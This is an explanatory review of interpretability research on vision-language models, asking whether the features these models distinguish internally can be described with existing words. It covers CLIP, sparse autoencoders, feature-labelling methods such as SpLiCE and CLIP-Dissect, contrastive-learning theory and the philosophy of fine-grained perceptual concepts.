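# Can words explain what multimodal AI models distinguish internally?

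## Features, labels and what it means to lack a word

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes both images and text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search picture collections with typed phrases, and answer questions about charts and documents. Inside the model, an image is represented as lists of numbers called activations. To explain the model's behaviour, researchers look for patterns in the activations and label them with words such as "dog" or "water". This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

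Labelling what a network separates requires words for it, which people may not have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe machine concepts (M) and human concepts (H) as overlapping sets, with M − H containing the concepts that machines have and people lack. They assume that such concepts exist, and they expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. In a VLM, the model's own language component may also have no counterpart for something that the image component separates.

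### From an image to activations

One of the two main VLM designs pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the standard example. One network turns an image into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), another turns a caption into a vector, and a linear projection maps each into a shared space. Each training batch contained N = 32,768 real image-caption pairs, giving N² possible pairings of an image with a caption. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowered that of the other N² − N. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.

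To classify a photograph, a user lists the names of the candidate classes. The text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the model returns the name whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. A word therefore works as a direction in the vector space, and the image gets a score along it.

Words also shaped CLIP before training began. Its makers collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, from a list that started with words occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The training objective then favours visual differences that help to tell captions apart. Both the data collection and the objective push the image encoder towards differences that have names, but it can still learn others, since it can use any visual cue that correlates with a caption.

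The other main design feeds an image encoder's output into a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) described a simple version called LLaVA. A CLIP encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a trainable matrix converts each one into a vector of the same size as the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors in Qwen 2.5-VL, a later model of this kind, enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token (a unit of input, such as a word or part of a word). These vectors must be the right size, but they need not match the embedding of any actual word.

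Current systems build on this scheme. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of image features into a single visual token. The model also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), Brown, Hoang and colleagues give the example of a 224×224-pixel image, which is cut into 14×14-pixel squares and becomes 256 visual tokens. They note that most models still start from a pretrained image encoder, while some recent ones train the encoder together with the language model or do without one. In their own experiments, the training signal came only from predicting text, with no separate target for the visual tokens.

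"Language side" will mean the text encoder in the paired design and the language model in the other. A distinction can be lost before it reaches the language side. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that encoders trained to match images with text keep high-level meaning but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. If so, no labelling method applied after the encoder could recover those distinctions. The comparison by Brown and colleagues suggests that this loss may matter less in practice. At equal total training compute, encoders pretrained on image-text matching did about as well on visual questions as encoders trained from scratch. Models without an encoder did worse, especially at reading text and charts, which requires fine detail. But Brown and colleagues kept updating the pretrained encoders during later training, so their result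 doesn't show what an encoder with fixed weights discards.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activations that responds to some property of the input. This definition is deliberately loose. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the exact nature of features "a hotly debated topic" and uses a framework in which a feature can be a single neuron, a direction, a set of directions or even a non-linear structure.

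Single neurons make poor features because many of them fire in several unrelated contexts. One proposed reason is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons and spread each property over many of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the two steps, which look like this in slightly simplified symbols:

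z = σ(W(e − b) + c)

ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

In the first line, the encoding, e is the activation vector for one patch of an image. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset b, multiplies by a learned matrix W, adds another offset c, and applies a function σ that in the simplest version sets negative values to zero. The result, z, is a list of m numbers, longer than e. In the second line, the reconstruction, each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and the matching value in z is the amount of that direction present in the patch. Training makes ê as close to e as possible while keeping most of the z values at zero. A patch of riverbank might be encoded as a large amount of one direction and a little of another. Chiaburu and colleagues found features of this sort that a language model and most of their human participants labelled "water" and "branches".

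Neither equation includes a term for whether people can recognise a feature. An SAE can therefore meet every training condition (a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions, few active at once) without producing anything a person would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that the method assumes agreement with human concepts but does not ensure it. When nobody can name a dictionary feature, the vocabulary may lack a word for it, or the SAE may have divided the activations in an unhelpful way.

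### What a label has to do

A label is a word or phrase that someone offers as the meaning of a feature. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) labels features in the simplest way. Its features respond to text as well as images, so the method runs 98,619 words through the model and names each feature after the words that activate it most. For most features, these words agreed well with the images that activated the feature most. A "dog" feature, for example, fired on photographs, logos and written text. Other methods have a language model write a phrase or sentence as the label.

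Researchers want a label to distinguish a feature from similar ones, which is harder than finding a description that is true of the images that activate it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show pairs of SAE features that fire on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images but stand for different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. A label that names only the pattern fits both features, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

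Researchers also want a label to predict when its feature fires. To test this, Chiaburu and colleagues give a language model captions of image patches, with the feature's activation on each, and ask for the common concept. A language model then uses that explanation to estimate the feature's activation on each captioned patch from ten other images, five of which activate the feature strongly. The score is the correlation between estimated and true activations. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset, the SAEs reconstructed the encoder's activations well (an R² of at least 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but no combination's average score exceeded 0.44.

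A label can fit existing examples and still predict new ones badly. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature in a text-only language model that activates on the idiom "under one's belt". An automatic method had labelled it "belt". The label looked right on ordinary sentences, because those that strongly activated the feature did involve a belt. But new sentences written to fit the label mostly failed to activate the feature. The paper measures this with a score called clarity, |2p − 1|, where p is the share of comparisons in which a sentence written from the label activates the feature more than a randomly drawn sentence does. Clarity is 0 when the label is no help and 1 when it completely separates the two kinds of sentence.

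A label should also state what the feature does in the model. Researchers check this by steering, which means changing the feature's activation and observing the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Both facts are needed to see that its role is to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In their tests on several language models, labels based on activating inputs were usually better at predicting what triggers a feature, while labels based on its influence on the output were better at capturing its effect. Some features are easy to describe only by their inputs or only by their effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although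 the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Someone who looked only at those inputs could easily conclude that the feature had no name.

These steering tests come from models that write text, and they carry over most directly to VLMs that contain a language model. A paired-encoder VLM doesn't write text, so a feature's effect shows up instead in which captions the model ranks as most similar to an image.

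### Three things that may be missing

Suppose a VLM has a feature for the small sheath at the end of a shoelace, but a researcher cannot find a label for the feature. This could happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

People may lack a word that their language has. Many English speakers, for example, have never met "aglet", the word for the sheath on the end of a shoelace. A thing is nameable if speakers have an established word or short phrase for it that they apply consistently, so whether it is nameable depends on which speakers are meant. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which English speakers have to paraphrase.

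Alternatively, the model's language side may have no matching representation. "Aglet" is an English word, but if it hardly ever appeared in the training captions, the text encoder may have no useful vector for it. It is easy to conclude wrongly that a match is missing, because paired-encoder models place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most SAE features trained on such spaces respond mainly to images or mainly to text. A feature that hardly responds to text may therefore seem to have no verbal counterpart. Yet the same paper also reports pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that respond to related content. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) likewise treats shared concepts as lying along distinct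 directions for images and for text. An image feature may thus be nameable even though its text partner is a separate feature in the SAE.

The last possibility is that the word exists and both sides represent the thing, but no working link connects them. Researchers can look for this with a representation probe, which reads an answer from the model's internal activations instead of its text output. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, asked VLMs to match points between two pictures. Even for object parts with ordinary names, the activations at the best-performing layer gave the right match more often than the written answer did. The language model therefore had information that it failed to use in its written answers, and adding words to English would not fix this.

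### Degrees of namelessness

Lacking a human word is also a matter of degree. The joint between a bicycle's head tube and its top tube has no everyday name, and Shahgir and colleagues class it as a "No-Name" point, but a reader can find it on a bicycle from the description in this sentence. Such a long description is harder to combine with other words than a short name would be. Hewitt and colleagues ask their readers to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of using the word, and point to compounds such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

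A random squiggle is harder to put into words. One person might call it a bent fork and another a running dog, and neither description would let a stranger pick it out from twenty other squiggles. A list of coordinates can describe the curve exactly enough for a computer to draw it. But people could not apply such a list by eye, and they would not settle on it, or on any phrase, on their own.

People do not perceive some other differences at all without training. This is true of some of the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. A description of such a difference may be correct but useless to a reader who cannot yet see what it refers to.

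A VLM feature could fall under any of these headings, and its images alone may not show which. Gu and colleagues say that many of the features they studied in fine-grained datasets of birds and cars are hard for humans to describe. That could mean that a good description would be long, that no two observers would choose the same one, or that an ornithologist could describe bird features that the researchers could not.

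### What would count as an answer

The question "Can words explain this feature?" is too loose to test, because the answer could always be yes if the explanation can be any length and isn't meant for a particular reader. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for inventing new words, concede that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome.

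Failures are also hard to interpret. A single description that passes the tests shows that a distinction can be described, but a description may fail because of the method that produced it. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own scores. The captions drop visual detail before the language model searches for a concept, so a low score cannot be attributed to the feature alone. It is much easier to collect evidence on whether a given method or model finds a description than on whether the distinction can be described at all.

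Both can be restated as questions that experiments can address. The questions concern a feature that steering has shown to affect a VLM's output, and a description of it short enough for people to use. First, can a reader who has not seen the feature's images use the description to tell the feature apart from similar ones, predict its activation on new images and foresee what changing it will do? Second, where one description fails, does another description, or a reader with different training, succeed?

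## Theoretical arguments about what words can carry

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues use the board game Go to illustrate how machine concepts can differ from human ones. In the second game of a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, some pattern on the board that people had not thought of, and note that nobody has yet identified it.

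Anyone who wants to study such a concept first needs a way to refer to it, and a new word provides one. To understand the concept, they say, the learner must also be capable of grasping it with some help, a condition they borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The AlphaZero concepts probably met this condition because the learners were world champions.

Hewitt and colleagues think that reusing old words, though simpler than coining new ones, encourages researchers to see what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The label isn't bad, but it makes it easy for readers to assume that the unit matches the human notion of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the two concepts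 overlap only partly and that someone still has to find out where they differ.

They also expect the pressures that shape ordinary vocabulary to keep new words at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while a word as broad as "thing" applies to everything and so tells a listener very little.

The simplest reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that existing vocabulary is enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so on this view researchers need better methods for turning machine concepts into sentences. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description may exist for any concept, so the two sides disagree less than their paper's title suggests. They still disagree about how much is lost when people have to work with long descriptions.

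A second group of opponents expects the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow, because the overlap has already increased as models advanced from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code. Hewitt and colleagues answer that people still cannot make sense of adversarial examples, inputs with a small and apparently meaningless change that makes a model fail. They add that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what such systems do. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people may be able to follow an explanation of a move they couldn't find themselves, and the chess champions did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts.

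Others want an exhaustive map of a model's circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out its computations. Hewitt and colleagues object that mapping becomes impractical as models grow, and that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without understanding the worm. They reply to those who want as little abstraction as possible that no level of detail is obviously the right one, since one could describe layers, single units, program code or even the atoms in the chip. Even a complete map would not solve the naming problem, because each entry would still need a description of what that part of the network responds to.

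### Counting descriptions

A rough count tests the concession about long descriptions. The word list that *Sparse CLIP* used for labelling has 98,619 entries, which gives 98,619², or about 9.7 billion, ordered pairs. That is roughly 176,000 pairs for each of the model's 55,296 features. There are about 959 trillion ordered three-word combinations.

A trained network has a limited number of features, and researchers care about the ones that respond in a regular way to new images. There are enough possible descriptions for those features. There would be too few if a feature could be any grouping of images. Just 34 images can be divided into those that activate a feature and those that do not in 2³⁴ ways, about 17 billion, which is more than the number of word pairs. To cover every grouping, descriptions would have to get longer as the collection grew, until they were little more than lists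 of images.

The obstacle is that people don't agree on what each description refers to. Most of the 9.7 billion word pairs, such as "teapot Thursday", have no settled meaning. Twenty random squiggles need only twenty distinct labels, and billions are available, but people would not agree on which label goes with which squiggle. Numbering the squiggles from 1 to 20 would work immediately, but only for people who have the numbered sheet. Each number would be a new word that people learn from an example.

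People can also agree on what an unfamiliar phrase means because they agree on what its parts mean. For example, anyone who knows the names of the two tubes can understand the description of the bicycle joint. Those who think existing vocabulary is sufficient rely on this, and it works in many cases. It fails when none of the familiar parts varies with the difference that needs describing.

### Shades finer than colour words

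Philosophers have argued about a similar mismatch in human perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans assumed that people have fewer colour concepts than shades they can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* illustrates the point with two colour chips, red27 and red29. A viewer without expert knowledge of colour can see that they differ but can only judge that both are red.

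John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that people can use pointing to form concepts as fine-grained as their experience. Someone who looks at a sample and says "that shade" expresses a concept of exactly that shade, because the sample supplies the detail the words leave out. A passage quoted in Ablondi's *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* suggests that the concept applies to a thing if its colour cannot be told apart from the sample's. McDowell later changed the phrase to "coloured thus". According to Bermúdez and Cahen's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2015), he did so after critics objected to the general term "shade".

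McDowell also required the concept to last after the sample is gone, if only briefly. Kelly (2001) bases his objection on this requirement in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*. Someone choosing paint compares two similar chips, prefers one, then drops both and can no longer tell which was which. The person could see the difference while the chips were side by side, but did not gain the ability to recognise either shade again. If having a concept requires that ability, Kelly concludes, people can see a difference between two shades without having even a "that shade" concept of either.

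Some defenders of McDowell's position have relaxed the requirement. They could also say that the person had a single concept, "that difference", instead of one for each shade, and Kelly admits he isn't sure how to answer this second suggestion. The dispute is about what a perceiver can think, so settling it either way would not show that a written label can convey the shade. A reader who cannot see the sample cannot tell which shade "that shade" refers to. A researcher can likewise point to the images that activate a feature and say "this". Kelly's paint chip example suggests a useful check, which is whether someone who has seen those images can still recognise a new example after the images are removed.

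### What contrastive training rewards

For a VLM's language side, whether a visual difference has a usable counterpart depends on training. Researchers call CLIP's training objective contrastive, because it sets real image-caption pairs against mismatched ones. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give the standard form of this objective. For image i in a batch, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

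loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own caption relative to the others. CLIP-style training averages this loss with a second loss that compares each caption with every image in the batch.

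A two-dimensional example shows how encoding a detail that captions omit can raise the loss. Suppose the caption "dog" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has (−1, 0), and no caption mentions whether the animal faces left or right. If the image encoder ignores direction, every dog photograph gets the vector (1, 0). Its similarity is 1 with "dog" and −1 with "cat", and with τ = 1 the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. If the encoder instead records direction in the second coordinate, dogs facing left might get (0.8, 0.6) and dogs facing right (0.8, −0.6). The similarities shrink to 0.8 and −0.8, and the loss rises to about 0.18. The text encoder cannot match both image vectors in the second coordinate, because the caption is "dog" in both cases.

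The image encoder could keep this detail with little increase in the loss, especially with hundreds of dimensions to spare. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training, and lowering τ from 1 to 0.8 in this example brings the loss back to 0.13. But nothing in the objective would connect the direction that encodes the detail with the words "left" and "right", since no caption in the training data links them.

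### What an ideal encoder keeps

Daunhawer and colleagues prove a theorem about where this kind of training leads under ideal conditions. They treat an image x₁ and its caption x₂ as two products of hidden factors:

x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁)

x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

The factors in c, called content, have the same values in the image and the caption. Those in s, called style, affect both, but their values may differ between the two, so the caption's version is written s̃. The factors in m₁ affect only the image, and those in m₂ affect only the caption. An image detail that captions never reflect therefore belongs to m₁.

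The theorem makes demanding assumptions about the data. All the factors vary continuously, and their joint probability density is smooth and positive almost everywhere. The functions f₁ and f₂ are smooth and have smooth inverses, so a complete image or caption determines every factor that produced it. Every style factor has some chance of changing between image and caption. The factors that belong to only the image or only the caption vary independently of everything else.

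There are further assumptions about the encoders g₁ and g₂. Both are smooth functions, and each outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content factors, all between 0 and 1. Training reaches the minimum of an idealised loss that stands for comparison with an unlimited number of mismatched pairs:

E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½[H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))]

The first term is the average distance between the encodings of an image and its caption. H is entropy, which measures how widely the encodings spread out.

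Under these conditions, each encoder's output is a reversible function of c. Informally, the distance term can reach zero only if both outputs depend only on the factors that the image and caption always share, which excludes image-only factors. Rewarding entropy prevents the encoders from discarding any of the shared factors, since that would leave part of the available space unused.

The guarantee is of limited help in labeling features, because it covers the content factors as a block and leaves open how the output combines them. If the content consists of an object's shape and position, every number in the output could mix the two, so even this ideal encoder might have no single direction that matches "teapot" or "top left".

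In simulations with matching assumptions, Daunhawer and colleagues predicted content almost perfectly from the encodings (R² between 0.95 and 1.00) but could not predict the modality-specific factors at all (R² of 0.00). The R² for style was also 0.00 when the factors were independent, but it rose as high as 0.89 when style depended on content.

They also generated images of three-dimensional scenes with captions. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position, and named its colour using a palette that varied between captions, but never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. The trained encodings preserved shape and position unless they had fewer than about three or four dimensions. They also preserved colour when they had enough dimensions. They mostly lost the details that the captions omitted, even when they had more dimensions.

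The omitted details are easy to put into words, such as that a background is blue or a teapot is upside down. The theorem and the experiment therefore concern what the captions contain, not what a language can express. As with "aglet", a property can have a name and still lack a counterpart on the language side. If the text reliably included a code for a property, that property could be aligned even without an everyday name.

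Natural captions break several of the theorem's assumptions. Words are discrete, and so is the captions' phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues' encodings kept a moderate amount of information about that phrasing, although the theorem predicts that they should keep none. A word such as "red" fits the scheme badly because it covers a range of shades, so the caption neither specifies the image's exact shade nor omits colour. Daunhawer and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of content factors must be known or estimated, and that mistakes and occlusions can break the match between an image and its caption.

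### When captions mention only some things

The assumption furthest from ordinary practice is that content always appears in the caption. One person captions a photograph "my dog" and another "brown spaniel asleep on the stairs". In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) study the effects of "information imbalance", where an image contains more information than its caption. They support an informal argument with experiments but don't prove a theorem.

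The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it cannot adapt its output to what the caption mentions. On average, it does best by emphasising what captions are likely to mention, usually the main object, and giving less likely details a smaller scale or fewer dimensions. This limits how closely images and captions can match. Once training reaches that limit, it can reduce the loss further only by moving mismatched images and captions apart, which Schrodi and colleagues think produces the modality gap.

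They tested the argument on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. Every caption named the digit, and the researchers varied how many of the other attributes it listed while keeping the images the same. As captions became more complete, the modality gap and the bias towards objects both shrank, and accuracy improved. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it started out large. In an experiment on real photographs, CLIP models trained on full captions also had a smaller gap than models trained on captions with half or three quarters of the text removed.

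The bias towards objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image contains it, not on how common the word is. In LAION-2B, a large set of web images with captions, words for attributes occur more often than words for objects. But "red" may be a very common word even if captions usually don't mention that a particular object is red. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed the role of caption mentions by training five models on the digit images. For each model, every caption mentioned a different chosen property, and the model became biased towards that property.

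A model can give attributes less emphasis than objects without losing information about them. Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 pretrained models and found that most were biased towards objects, but the size of the bias had no clear relation to how well a model recognised attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes.

Real image encoders also keep some of what the ideal encoder would discard. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that widely used models such as CLIP and SigLIP contain modality-specific information in directions separate from the shared ones. This is unsurprising because practice departs from the theorem in several ways. The encoders have spare capacity, training stops short of a perfect optimum, and an unmentioned detail may help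 predict a mentioned one. The theorem also applies only to the final vector used in the loss. A model like LLaVA instead takes a grid of features from the image encoder, and those features may retain details that the final vector loses.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also explain why an SAE may divide up the surviving information badly. Many different dictionaries can account for the same activations, so no method can generally recover the underlying concepts from data without further assumptions. They show this with artificial data built from a known dictionary in which shared concepts had the same direction for both modalities. An ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of concept use with an accuracy of only 0.29. Adding a small training term that rewarded similar codes for paired inputs raised this to 0.52, although both SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

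### Whether vision and language models converge

Information imbalance also affects the evidence for convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways. It finds that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds match more closely in which items they place close together or far apart. The paper suggests that all such models are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality, and names this hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

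This claim differs from the one Hewitt and colleagues reject, which is about machines and people, but it bears indirectly on the dispute. If a model trained only on text arranges things the way a model trained only on images does, then text already carries much of what can be learned from images. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and reports that vision and language models share distinctions fine enough to reflect human judgments.

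Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can agree with each other more than the two sides of a VLM that was trained to make them match. But they still agree much less than two vision models or two language models do.

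Schrodi and colleagues found a similar weakness inside VLMs. For each class of object, they ranked its nearest neighbours twice, once by its images and once by its name, and measured how far the two rankings differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). With 100 classes, CLIP and SigLIP both scored about 0.5, the average for unrelated rankings.

Some measured similarity may have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers only language models, reports a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. According to the paper, the models start out similar because they share an architecture, and training makes them less alike. Huh and colleagues compared vision with language, so this result doesn't refute them, but it shows why a high score should be compared with the score for untrained models.

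The tests have a more basic limitation for distinctions without words. Researchers give photographs to one model and their captions to a language model, then compare the two. If two different photographs have the same caption, the language model receives the same text twice and must represent both photographs identically. Better captions would reduce the problem, but only for differences that someone can describe in words.

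*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect a model's output, which gives stronger evidence than measuring their similarity alone. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the internal direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly match between vision models and language models after a rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to part of an image's representation in a vision-language model, the model reported a different object in that part of the image. This is good evidence that vision and language models handle named objects in similar ways. But the method assigns directions only to words in the vocabulary or to the classes of an image classifier, so it cannot test distinctions that have no corresponding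 word or class.

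## Methods that match features to a fixed list of words

One way to label a feature is to pick from a list of words chosen in advance. A researcher finds a direction in the model's activations for each word, then reports the words whose directions best match the feature. This method almost always returns a word, even when none of them fits well.

### From example images to word directions

In 2018 Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues published an early method that uses pictures to find a concept's direction in a network's activations, called a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and records one layer's activations for each. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped group. The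 researcher can then move a zebra photograph's activations slightly in this direction to test whether the network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

The photographs define this direction, and the word only names the collection. The method would therefore work for a property without a name, but only if someone had noticed it and gathered examples.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, make the words part of the classifier. To identify a bird's species, for example, one network scores an image for concepts such as "red head" and "white chest", and a second, usually a single linear layer, predicts the species from those scores. Someone who sees that the "red head" score is wrong can correct it and see how the prediction changes. The first of these models needed people to label the concepts in the training images. VLMs removed that requirement, because the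 similarity between a phrase's vector and the image's vector can serve as the concept score. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models add the same two steps to an already trained network.

Researchers often build the list by asking a language model to describe each class. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *V2C-CBM* that many of its answers describe nothing visible. For the passionflower, the answers included that it grows in parts of Africa and has a sweet fragrance.

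CLIP can also help label neurons in other vision models. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, runs the same images through CLIP and the network under study. Each neuron has a list of activations, one per image, and each candidate word has a list of CLIP similarity scores for the same images. The neuron's label is the word whose scores follow its activations most closely.

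This means CLIP limits which of the network's distinctions the words can describe. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that bottlenecks built from CLIP scores interpret a network through CLIP's measure of similarity instead of the network's own. Neuron labels chosen with CLIP scores have the same weakness. If a neuron responds differently to two textures but CLIP gives both the same score for every word, no word's scores can match the difference in the neuron's responses.

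Researchers can directly compare features in CLIP's own shared space with text vectors. They label each feature with the word v whose text vector t(v) has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction d. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) say that this works well for the broad features in their SAE but fails for fine-grained ones. They trained the SAE so that its first features capture coarse content and later ones add detail. A "leatherback turtle" feature might therefore encode only what distinguishes leatherbacks from other turtles, and a text vector for the whole animal would match it poorly.

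Their remedy is to find the broader features that are usually active whenever the fine-grained one is, add those features' directions to its own, and search the list again. When this produces a good label, the earlier search failed because of the method, not because English lacked the words. People who saw the features' top images gave names that were closer to the resulting labels than to randomly drawn labels, though this is a weak test.

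*Sparse CLIP* names features by how strongly each word activates them, without comparing directions. Its word list combines the first word of each synonym set in WordNet, a lexical database, with the 20,000 most common English words. The words that activate a feature most strongly are not always its name. For example, a feature that the paper calls "British" responds to images of currency, buildings and food, but its strongest words are mostly names of cities. A feature's best label can also change during training, as when one changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham".

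### Splitting a vector into several words

A single word rarely covers everything in an image. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild an image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of text vectors. Their method, SpLiCE, chooses the weights that minimise

‖Cw − v‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with every weight at least 0

Here v is the image's vector, each column of C is the text vector of one word or two-word phrase, and w holds the weights. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, and raising λ leaves fewer words with a weight above zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because they are hard to interpret. For example, "night" could be seen as the negative of "day", but "tiger" has no obvious negative.

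The list has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in web captions. To reduce the modality gap, the method subtracts the average image vector from each image's vector and the average text vector from each word's vector. It typically assigns 5 to 20 words to an image.

These words can be informative. The method described curly-coated retrievers, a breed of dog, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Its ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100, a standard image collection, included "swimwear" and "bra". Bhalla and colleagues checked the 600 pictures in that class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, underwear or partial undress. In another test, they set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

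A reader who sees only the word that the method prints can't tell how much of the feature is missing. Suppose that "striped" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "blue" has (0, 1, 0), and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). With no sparsity penalty, the best fit is 0.6 of "striped" and none of "blue". The squared length of the feature is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, of which "striped" accounts for 0.36, or 36%. The other 64% is the residual, the part left over after the best fit. A sparsity penalty would shrink the weight on "striped", to 0.5 if λ is 0.1. In both cases the method prints "striped", although most of the feature is missing.

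A different feature with the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) would also get 0.6 of "striped". The cosine similarity between the two features is −0.28, so the angle between them is larger than the angle between "striped" and "blue". The fit still describes them identically because they differ only along the third coordinate, which no word on the list covers.

The residual depends on the word list and the rules for combining its entries, so the third coordinate could still be named. If someone added "glossy" with the direction (0, 0, 1), the first feature would be exactly 0.6 of "striped" plus 0.8 of "glossy". The ban on negative weights can also create a residual that has a simple description. A feature with the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) would be "striped and not blue" in plain English, but the method would again output only "striped" and leave out 64%.

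### What real word lists leave out

Bhalla and colleagues compared the 15,000 entries in their word list with 15,000 random directions in the same 512-dimensional space. The words often rebuilt the original vectors no better than the random directions did, as measured by cosine similarity. The words did much better on tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying images by name.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that CLIP's vectors contain both meaning and non-semantic "noise", and that words recover the meaning. The better task results support the claim that words recover meaning, but calling the rest noise is harder to justify because the experiment doesn't examine what the rest contains. In their theory, they count camera orientation and lighting as non-semantic, although people have words for both, and their own decompositions included "macro shot" and a phrase for black and white.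 Many ImageNet classes are animals with names that don't fit into two words, such as the red-breasted merganser. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the list, accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably, so some of what had been missing could be named.

SpLiCE assumes that CLIP combines concepts by addition. Part of the residual may exist because this assumption is only approximately true, rather than because concepts are missing from the list. Bhalla and colleagues tested the assumption by placing two pictures on one blank canvas and trying to rebuild the canvas's vector from the vectors of the two pictures. The average cosine similarity was about 0.76. The square of the cosine gives the share of squared length that a best fit explains, so about 42% remained unexplained, even though the fit used CLIP's own vectors for everything on the canvas.

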